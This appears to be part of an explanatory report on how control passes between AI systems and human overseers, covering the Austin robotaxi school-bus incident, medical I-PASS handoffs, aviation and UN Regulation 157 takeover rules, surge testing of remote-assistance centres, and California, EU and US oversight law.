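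The opposite mistake is to make the AI depend on handoffs. Some versions of learning to defer train the model to concentrate on the cases it will keep, at the expense of those it is likely to pass on. Alves and colleagues instead trained their model on every case. They argue that a specialised model will do badly if people become unavailable, because it will then have to decide the cases it is worst at.

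Mistakes by a fleet's software are also more likely to happen all at once. An assistant who misjudges a dark junction may get one car into trouble, but the same mistake in software that every car runs may affect hundreds on the same evening. Before an operator removes a type of request, it should therefore test the AI on those decisions in conditions where many would arise together. If the AI's risk has fallen from 8% to 2%, it no longer needs to hand over control under the rule, even when an assistant is free, but the risk is still 8% if the operator removes the requests only because its staff are busy.

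## What should be said and confirmed when control changes hands?

Even a well-timed handoff to the right person can fail because of what the two sides tell each other. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped to pick up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. The robotaxi stopped and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

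There was no crash. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), six vehicles passed the bus, four of them after the robotaxi had stopped and before the assistant replied. The moving traffic may have made the signals look inactive, but this is a guess. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause. It does not attribute the wrong answer to workload or report how busy the assistant was.

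### What a one-word answer can't check

The car's question combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" could mean that the assistant saw some other vehicle, a bus with its signals off, or a picture too poor to show any signals. The car couldn't tell which of these the assistant meant. The question also left out that the car would drive on after a "No".

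The car could have exposed the mistake by replying that it was about to pass a bus whose stop arms were folded, then waiting for the assistant to agree. The assistant would have had to look for the stop arms before agreeing, which takes a few seconds. Since a wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait unnecessarily, while a wrong "No" may lead it to hit a child, the car could ask for confirmation only when the answer is "No".

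All seven companies that answered the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey assured it that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality", and Waymo wrote that its driving system can reject suggestions "if it deems it appropriate". Markey's office thinks the Austin incident casts doubt on those assurances.

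The assurance may be true of most bad advice. A car can reject advice to drive into a wall because it detects the wall. But it is least able to reject a wrong answer to its own question, because it asks about things it can't judge well by itself. If it had clearly detected that the stop arms were out, it wouldn't have needed to ask. A single incident doesn't show how often cars accept wrong answers, and the companies haven't published how often their cars reject advice.

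Markey's office also asked whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or had received outdated information over a slow connection. A missing US licence seems unlikely, since only Waymo assistants who work abroad can do the job with just a local licence. Outdated information would require an unusually slow connection, because the usual delay is a fraction of a second and the bus was standing still.

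Better confirmation would help only when a car sends a request. In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles after several reports of its cars passing school buses. In November 2026, the federal road safety regulator opened a further query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

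### What doctors tell each other at the end of a shift

Hospitals have tested a much fuller kind of handoff. I-PASS is a checklist for what an outgoing doctor tells the incoming one about each patient. Suppose the patient is a girl with asthma:

- **I**llness severity comes first. The outgoing doctor warns that she could get worse tonight, so the incoming doctor knows to pay attention.
- The **p**atient summary covers why she came in, how she has responded to treatment and what the plan is.
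- The **a**ction list contains the jobs left to do, such as checking her oxygen level at ten o'clock.
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans cover what might go wrong and how to respond. If her oxygen falls below an agreed level, for example, the incoming doctor should call a senior colleague.
- In the **s**ynthesis by the receiver, the incoming doctor repeats the main points, and the outgoing doctor can correct any mistakes.

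Starmer, Spector and colleagues introduced the I-PASS handoff programme on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). They counted errors in 10,740 admissions and compared a six-month period before the programme with the same months about a year later.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
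| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The small declines in medication errors and unpreventable harm were not statistically significant. Better handoffs shouldn't affect unpreventable harm, so the lack of a significant change there makes it less likely that the hospitals were treating healthier children or recording fewer problems. Spoken handoffs took 2.4 minutes per patient before the change and 2.5 after it.

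The study had no control group, so other improvements over the same period could explain part of the result. The nurses who collected the data knew which period they were in. Two doctors who didn't know the period then classified each incident, but they agreed only moderately well. One hospital also contributed a lot to the overall result, as its rate fell from 54.0 errors per 100 admissions to 29.8. The combined reduction at the other eight was about 17%.

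Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At two of the other three, the error rate rose slightly. So a more complete message doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. Besides a checklist, the programme included a two-hour workshop, role-play, and senior doctors who observed handoffs and gave feedback. Starmer and colleagues couldn't tell which parts mattered most. A company that copied only the checklist into its software would leave out training and feedback that may have helped reduce errors.

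### What AI systems can borrow from I-PASS

Several elements carry over easily. A remote assistant with three open requests needs to know which is most urgent before reading any of them. A contingency plan helps someone who may get another call in a minute. The receiver's synthesis gives the other side a chance to notice a misunderstanding, and the Austin car had no equivalent.

The conditions are very different, though, because doctors hand over at a planned time to a colleague with similar training who can ask questions. The two and a half minutes they took per patient would be far too long for handing over control of a car in a traffic lane. The study also recorded only how the doctors spent their time, not their cognitive load while they talked.

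Restating an instruction is weaker evidence of understanding when an AI does it than when a person does. A doctor who restates a plan in her own words has probably thought about it, but a language model can restate an instruction perfectly and still lose it from its context window later. The software should therefore also check a separate list of restrictions before each action.

### Who has the controls?

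I-PASS transfers knowledge, whereas pilots use a shorter routine to settle who is flying. The pilot giving up control says, "You have the controls." The other pilot takes the controls and replies, "I have the controls." The first pilot then confirms, "You have the controls." The first pilot keeps flying until the second answers.

Announcing and confirming a change of control prevents two pilots from steering against each other, or an interval in which neither is steering. The BEA report on Air France 447 describes how, as the aircraft fell, one co-pilot called "controls to the left" and took priority for his sidestick, and the other took it back almost at once without announcing it. A full exchange would have settled who was flying, though neither pilot would have learned from it that the aircraft had stalled.

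Automation sometimes disengages before anyone confirms taking control. On the Comair flight, the autopilot disconnected in a steep bank. A system that followed the pilots' routine would have warned the crew earlier and, if it still could, kept flying until one of them took over.

### Ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies this principle to cars. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without the driver's input, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic.

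Such a car has to check that the driver is available before any handoff begins. It needs at least two signs from the past 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. If it doesn't detect them, it warns her, and after at most 15 seconds of warnings it asks her to take over. It also asks her to take over if she unbuckles her seat belt or leaves her seat for more than a second. These checks can detect a sleeping driver, but they may miss that a driver is absorbed in an argument on the phone, because she still blinks.

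When the car reaches its limits, the sequence is as follows:

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Asks the driver to take over, closes films or other entertainment on its screens, and keeps driving |
| Within 4 seconds | Makes the request more insistent |
| After 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop |
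| After stopping | Switches the system off and stays where it is until the driver moves it |

The driver can take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while she holds the wheel. She can also switch the system off, but a single accidental touch must not be enough, so the manufacturer may require a double press. The car must make sure she has hold of the steering when she switches the system off. As in the takeover experiments, these actions don't show that she has noticed the van beside her.

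Ten seconds is long enough for most drivers to respond, although the drivers in Merat's study took much longer to steer steadily. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, normally the hardest braking intended for this manoeuvre under the regulation, takes another 163 metres. For an event known in advance, such as the end of a motorway, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before reaching it. If it didn't slow down while waiting, it would have to make the request more than half a kilometre ahead.

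For unexpected roadworks or missing lane markings, the car signals the driver to take over as soon as it detects them, which may be much later. It may slow down while it waits, and it must brake harder or swerve if a collision is imminent. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop immediately. Ten seconds is therefore the normal minimum, but it isn't guaranteed.

These timings come from the version that took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) lists a later supplement as adopted. Its summary of that supplement covers lane changes and terminology and mentions no new takeover timings. Newer cars may fall under different rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under a separate UN regulation on automated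 driving systems.

The regulation also requires the driver to switch the system on deliberately to return control to the car. The system may start only if she is available, it has passed its own checks and the road is suitable. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, she can't switch it on again until she has restarted the car.

### When the AI writes the handoff note

A car can request a takeover with a chime and a symbol, but a remote operator who has been looking at something else needs an explanation. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) had an AI model write one for people supervising a small autonomous boat from shore.

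After an alert, the model receives a camera image with up to 15 possible paths drawn on it. It chooses either one cautious path or holding position, and writes a short note for the operator. The boat follows the path until the operator takes over with a joystick. In five trials in a harbour, a flag on a buoy warned of divers in the water. In one trial, the model described the flag and the open channel in its note, inferred that people or equipment might be below, and recommended passing slowly to the left of the buoy.

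All five operators could take control and dock the boat. Afterwards they asked for a permanent and obvious display of who was in control. They disliked dividing their attention between the map and the camera, and wanted the hazard's name, distance and direction on the camera image. They also preferred short phrases to dense text and wanted to know when the system had last seen the hazard.

These suggestions are useful, but the study was very small. Christensen and colleagues used one scenario, triggered the alert by hand and interviewed the operators, but did not compare different notes or measure the operators' load. The model took about 30 seconds to respond, so an operator could have been left waiting for a note when she most needed it.

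The researchers also tested the model's choices on 40 harbour scenes, using a panel of people to judge which paths were acceptable. A faster setup, which took the most common of three answers, chose an acceptable path in 68% of scenes. Always steering to the right was acceptable in 50%, and always holding position in 45%. With so few scenes, these differences are uncertain.

Models were better at understanding a scene than at choosing what to do. A note can therefore describe the hazard correctly and still recommend a bad action, and an operator who sees that the description is accurate may be more inclined to trust the recommendation. That effect on trust is an inference, but it is a reason to separate what the AI has observed from what it proposes. Models also sometimes mistook divers' flags and people in the water for buoys. The note would then misidentify the hazard, and the operator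 could discover the error only by looking at the camera image.

An agent's handoff note about a long task may omit whatever the agent has lost track of, just as its report on its own load may. Ordinary software should therefore fill in some details from records, such as the last temperature in each van or the number of failed actions.

### An illustrative message

The delivery agent originally asked the dispatcher only whether it could move the medicines to van 12. This invented message gives her more to work with:

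| Part | Message |
|---|---|
| Situation | Refrigerated medicines are in the depot cold room. Their van is snowed in. Proposed replacement: van 12. |
| Actions tried | Checked vans 3 and 9. Both are full. |
| Uncertainty | No cooling reading for van 12 today. |
| Deadline | 9:40, to reach the pharmacies before noon. |
| AI load | Context window 92% full. Messages from before 8:00 are available only as summaries. |
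| Fallback | Without a reply by 9:40, the medicines stay in the cold room. |
| Request | Will you take this decision? Reply with a van and its current temperature, or with "busy" and a time. |

The agent was certain about van 12, so it would never have included the line on uncertainty on its own. That line would have to come from a rule that every refrigerated load needs a recent temperature reading. In the line on AI load, the second sentence is more useful than the percentage because it shows the dispatcher which facts to check. If she remembers that a mechanic called at seven, she knows that the agent may have lost the details.

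If she is free, she might reply that she will take the decision, that van 12's cooling is broken, and that the agent should use van 15, which is at 4 degrees. The agent then repeats the two things that matter, the new van and its temperature, and waits a few seconds for a correction before acting.

If she is on the phone with the driver in the ditch, she types "busy 10:00". The agent confirms that the medicines will stay in the cold room and that it will ask again at ten. The pharmacies get their delivery late, but the medicines don't spoil. She has also given the agent some information about her load without wearing a sensor.

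A hurried "yes" would not count as an acceptance, because it names neither a van nor a temperature. The agent would go on to its fallback, which keeps the medicines where they are. This applies the lesson from Austin, where a single word was enough to send the car past the bus. She could still invent a temperature to get rid of the message, and probably would if she had to answer fifty a day.

Once she has chosen a van, she returns control by asking the agent to plan the route and avoid van 12 until the mechanic clears it. The agent confirms both instructions and that she remains responsible for the driver in the ditch. The software then stores the restriction on van 12 outside the context window, where a summary can't weaken it. Similarly, a programmer who has repaired files by hand needs to name them, and the agent needs to reread them before continuing.

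### How much time does a longer message cost?

The message has a little over 80 words and takes about 20 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, compared with two or three seconds for the original question. It is worth the extra time when a vanload of medicines is at stake, but not when an agent's question is which of two empty roads to take.

Time pressure makes the problem worse. Christensen and colleagues cite a controlled study of remote ship operators in which having 20 seconds to respond instead of 60 materially affected takeovers, and a lack of decision support compounded the effect. Operators also did worse with three vessels than with one. They therefore need help most when they have the least time to read it, and a message that takes 20 seconds to read would leave them no time to act under the shorter limit.

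Confirmation takes time too. Suppose a remote assistant needs 30 seconds for each answer, and repeating it back adds five. If a wrong answer only means that the car has to ask again, and a fraction *e* of answers are wrong, the average time to settle a request without confirmation is:

time per settled request = 30 ÷ (1 − *e*) seconds

This exceeds 35 seconds only when more than one answer in seven is wrong, even if confirmation catches every mistake. Below that error rate, confirming every answer makes the queue longer. In the earlier fleet of forty assistants, it would cut capacity from 80 requests a minute to about 69. With each request causing 0.4 others, ordinary demand would be 67 a minute. That leaves so little spare capacity that clearing a backlog would take more than a day instead of three and a half hours.

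Confirmation is still worthwhile when a mistake could hurt someone, because the formula accounts only for time. A fleet could require it before a car passes a school bus or enters a street the fire brigade has closed, and skip it when the car is passing a parked van. The fleet has to list these cases in advance, and any car that can't classify its situation should request confirmation.

Messages can also come in layers. Christensen and colleagues recommend short, valuable text that the operator can expand. The dispatcher might first see only "Medicines: choose a van by 9:40, or they stay in the cold room. Van 12's cooling is unconfirmed." She could read that in about five seconds and, if busy, safely stop there. To approve van 12, she would have to open the rest, where the line about old messages might remind her of the mechanic's call.

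## How can a handoff protocol be tested, and what do regulators require?

A robotaxi's software may pass a test on thousands of simulated junctions, and its remote assistants may pass a test on sample questions, but neither test shows what happens when cars send 160 questions a minute to people who can answer 80. Testing people and AI separately can mislead even when there is only one question, because a person who has seen an AI's answer may judge the case differently than she would have alone.

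Testing an AI and its reviewer separately doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes the reviewer will catch. Suppose each, working alone, is wrong in 10 of 100 cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only about one case, so the company may expect the reviewer to catch nine of the AI's ten mistakes. But if she accepts whatever the AI proposes, she will catch none.

### Joint Activity Testing

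Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods test people and AI together using a method called Joint Activity Testing. They give people a range of difficult cases in which the AI performs well, moderately or badly, and report the results separately for each level of AI performance.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the researchers' largest study, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The experimental condition determined whether they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, AI notes highlighting relevant data, both,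 or neither.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The scale measures how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases, so a fall of 100% presumably means that they no longer told the two apart, and a larger fall means that they worried more about the wrong patients. Adding notes to a prediction made little difference, even when the data highlighted in the notes didn't support the prediction.

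The AI did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own, so combining the two should have worked well. But when a misleading prediction accompanied one of those cases, participants consistently got it wrong. Follow-up analyses suggested that they couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The researchers don't attribute this to laziness or to a deliberate choice to let the AI decide.

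An average would hide the cases where the AI makes performance worse. If the AI improved performance by 60% in 95 of 100 cases and worsened it by 110% in the other five, the average would still be a gain of 51.5%.

Most participants were undergraduates, and no real patient depended on their ratings. The study also tested reliance on advice rather than surges of handoffs. Each participant had ten cases and no queue of patients waiting, and no workload measurement appears in the published accounts. A surge test can still deliberately include bad AI performance, as this study did.

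### A surge test for a remote-assistance centre

The hypothetical fleet of 2,400 robotaxis and forty assistants could run such a test by having real assistants, at their usual screens, handle requests from simulated cars. The cars have to react to the answers. A car that gets no reply should stay where it is, block other cars and send another request. A fixed schedule of events, as in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, or a recording of old requests wouldn't show the effects of a late response.

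The requests also need to be correlated, meaning they share a cause and arrive together. Each run below lasts until the backlog clears or four hours pass. Each adds one difficulty to the previous run, so the company can see which difficulty its protocol can't handle.

| Run | Original requests per minute, for 15 minutes | Assistants | New difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary afternoon | 40 | 40 | None |
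| Local power cut | 80 | 40 | One district loses its traffic lights |
| Citywide power cut | 160 | 40 | Every district loses them |
| Missing staff | 160 | 30 | Ten assistants lose their connection |
| Degraded cars | 160 | 30 | Rain blurs the cameras, and cars misjudge more junctions |
| Wrong answers | 160 | 30 | Testers insert mistakes on both sides |

In the last run, testers have some cars propose a dangerous action, such as turning into a street that the fire brigade has closed, to see whether a busy assistant notices. They also replace a few of the assistants' correct answers with wrong ones, such as "No" to a question about a school bus's signals, to see whether the cars ask for confirmation.

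The earlier queue arithmetic predicts that with ten assistants missing, the backlog never clears if each request causes an average of 0.4 more. The test would show whether the company's other measures, such as telling cars to pull over, prevent this. It would also replace the invented 0.4 with a measured value.

The company should set its pass criteria before the first run and give them to someone outside the company. The thresholds here are invented:

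| Measure | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Waiting time | 99% of cars blocking traffic get an answer within one minute, and none waits more than three |
| Error rate by load | No more than 3% of answers are wrong, even in the busiest 15 minutes |
| Unsafe fallbacks | No car stops for more than two minutes in a junction, on a tram line or in an ambulance's path |
| Time to clear the backlog | No more than 60 minutes after the original surge ends |

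If the company chose the criteria afterwards, it could pick whichever figure looked best, such as the share of stopped cars that eventually drove on.

Testers should count errors separately for each level of load. If a fifth of the answers came during the surge, an overall error rate of 3% could combine 1% in quiet periods with 11% in the surge. Testers should also log conditions on the cars' side, such as how much of the view the rain has blurred, so they can tell a tired assistant's mistake from one caused by a bad picture.

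### Why average response time is not enough

In the simplest version of the citywide power cut, no request causes another. Cars send 3,600 requests in the 45 minutes from the start of the surge until the backlog clears. These wait 7.5 minutes on average and 15 minutes at most. The other 55,800 requests that day hardly wait at all, so the average for the whole day is 27 seconds. The company would therefore meet a 30-second target for the average wait, even though its cars had blocked junctions all over the city.

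The average time can also fall because assistants guess instead of looking, or because the software leaves out requests that cars abandoned, which may include the longest waits.

### What a passed test can't prove

A run with 2,400 requests and no unsafe fallback is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 800, or three cars in every such surge. By a standard statistical rule, the rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (at 95% confidence) when nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials. Cars that run the same software aren't independent, so testing several different surges would reveal more than testing one very large one.

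Assistants who know they are being tested will probably be more alert than usual, so some runs should come without warning. The company can't take forty people away from real cars for a test, so it would have to pay off-duty staff to take part. Morey, Rayo and Woods acknowledge that joint testing is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone. They also warn that no test before deployment can cover every situation, and that fixing one failure can introduce another. A final run could therefore use an event that the protocol doesn't mention, such as a flood, to see whether the staff can improvise.

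### California's rules of April 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since the DMV first allowed driverless operation in 2018. The state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis did not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

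California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* sets the rules on remote assistants for both test and commercial fleets. A company must train and certify each assistant for every type of request she receives, and she needs a valid driving licence, which may be foreign. The company must also describe to the DMV how it assigns requests and calculates the number of assistants it needs at a given time. The rules set no ratio of cars to assistants and no maximum wait for a car's request, and they don't require the company to show that its staffing method works when requests surge. Limits on working hours apply to remote drivers of heavy trucks but not to remote drivers of robotaxis.

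Since 1 July 2026, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* has required companies with commercial driverless cars to certify that their staff will answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The person who answers must have situational awareness of the car, so a recorded greeting or a general call centre wouldn't be enough. The 30-second limit also applies when an official at the scene uses the car's voice link.

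A company needs enough people free to answer to meet this limit. But it only has to certify that it will comply, and the limit doesn't cover requests from cars. During a blackout, a company could meet the limit by moving assistants from the cars' queue to the phones. More cars would then wait in the road, and officials would have more reason to call. This is an inference, but it could be checked with a surge test that included emergency calls.

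Emergency officials can also send a geofencing message, which marks an area that cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. San Francisco had asked Waymo for something similar after the blackout. Software can relay the message without waiting for a free assistant, so this rule is less vulnerable to overload than the phone line. But the two-minute limit covers only sending the instruction, so a car waiting for advice at a dark junction might receive it and still not move.

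The DMV will also collect reports on immobilised vehicles. Commercial fleets report quarterly, starting with the first full quarter after the rules took effect, and test fleets report monthly, starting 120 days after that date. Each test fleet report gives the time, the place, how many minutes the car stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at the same time within 50 metres of each other. Commercial fleets must include the same details, with exceptions for privately owned cars. The reports could help investigators find clusters, though they would still have to work out whether one stopped car had trapped the others.

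The reports could miss most of an event like the December blackout. The committee's paper defines immobilisation as a stop in a traffic lane that ends with someone retrieving the car, or with a person at the scene or a remote driver having to drive it. A car that waits 40 minutes for an answer and then drives on by itself doesn't seem to qualify, though the boundary isn't entirely clear, because the report also has a category for cars that moved on a remote assistant's command. Either way, the required fields don't include how long the car waited for an assistant or how many other requests were open.

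The DMV used to have no formal penalty short of suspending or revoking a permit, so in 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% fleet reduction with the robotaxi company Cruise. It can now respond to what it learns by ordering a company to run fewer cars, or to run them in a smaller area or for fewer hours. To have such a restriction lifted, the company must submit data on how it has fixed the problem, and results from a surge test would be well suited to this.

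Another state bill would add duties concerning remote assistants and local incident technicians, with civil penalties for violations (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1246 (Cortese)*, 2026).

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains that this oversight is meant to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, override their output and stop them. Another article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court might decide that support includes enough time, but the Act doesn't set a response time or a maximum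 number of systems per person, or require a surge test.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems, including systems used in employment and critical infrastructure, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, a change also shown in Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The new dates are fixed even if the technical standards meant to help companies comply aren't ready, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

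That law firm's summary lists vehicles among the products with the 2028 date. But the Act leaves most requirements for cars to EU vehicle law, so Article 14 would affect a robotaxi only indirectly. An ordinary coding agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

| Rule | Human required? | Response time | Adequate capacity | Proof under surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: remote assistants | Sets conditions for companies that use them | None for cars' requests | Company must describe how it decides staffing | Not required |
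| California: emergency calls, from 1 July 2026 | Yes | 30 seconds | Needed for these calls, and certified by the company | Not required |
| California: geofencing, from 1 July 2026 | No | Two minutes to instruct the fleet | Not addressed | Not required |
| California: reports on immobilised vehicles | No | None | Not addressed | Not required, though reports may reveal past surges |
| EU: Article 14, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | None | No measurable standard | Not required |

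UN Regulation 157 does give a driver a set time to respond, but she has only one car to take over.

### Do oversight laws assume capacity they don't secure?

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that laws such as the AI Act require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can oversee anything. If the law requires vigilance that people can't sustain, it practically guarantees they will fail, and they may then take the blame for a badly designed system. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. They include available time and resources among the conditions for effective oversight.

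The criticism is somewhat unfair to Article 14, which requires more than a person's presence. Its weakness is that it deals mainly with the design of the system. A provider could supply a clear display and a working stop button, and its customer could give one employee 500 systems to watch. A regulator or court would have to decide whether that employee had the necessary support, perhaps only after an accident.

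Htin wants courts to treat a company as negligent if it puts a person in charge of an AI without designing the work around human attention. Htin suggests, among other measures, deliberate friction, such as making a judge record her own reasoning before she sees an AI's risk score. This might have helped the nursing students, whose judgement the predictions strongly influenced. But friction takes time, as confirmation does, so a fleet should reserve it for decisions that could hurt someone. Htin also recommends training people on situations where the AI fails, and a surge test would give them some of that practice.

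### Should the law set a staffing ratio?

The BUILD America 250 Act, a May 2026 transport bill that the US Congress has considered, would require the Department of Transportation to cap how many driverless trucks one remote assistant or dispatcher can be responsible for at a time, according to CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*. It would also require remote staff to work in the United States or its territories, as Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) reports. The location rule may answer security concerns, but it does not address workload.

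Senator Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance for robotaxis and is working on a bill to regulate it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. In January, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced an earlier bill, the AV Safety Data Act, which would make companies report unplanned stoppages. These could include the long waits that California's reports may miss, depending on how the regulator defined an unplanned stoppage.

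A cap on vehicles per assistant is easy to check and would rule out the worst understaffing, but the right number differs between fleets. The invented fleet would need eighty assistants, one for every 30 cars, to answer 160 requests a minute. On an ordinary afternoon, they would be busy only a quarter of the time, which could cause the problems of underload. If the company improved its cars so that they could cross dark junctions safely without advice, forty assistants might be enough. A cap of 30 cars per assistant would still require eighty, so the company would have less reason to make that improvement.

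The *Remote Assistance Investigation Report* from Senator Markey's office argues that standards for remote assistance should vary with how autonomous the vehicles are. Companies also know when their requests peak and can change staffing from hour to hour, which a regulator can't do for them. These are good reasons to let companies choose their own staffing ratios.

Outsiders currently have to trust companies' staffing choices, since the companies haven't disclosed how often their assistants intervene. A regulator could let each company decide how many assistants to use but require it to pass a surge test. California already asks companies to describe how they decide on staffing and to provide a safety case that covers operations, so the DMV could ask for test results too. The DMV would have to vary the surges, or companies would prepare only for the one they expected.
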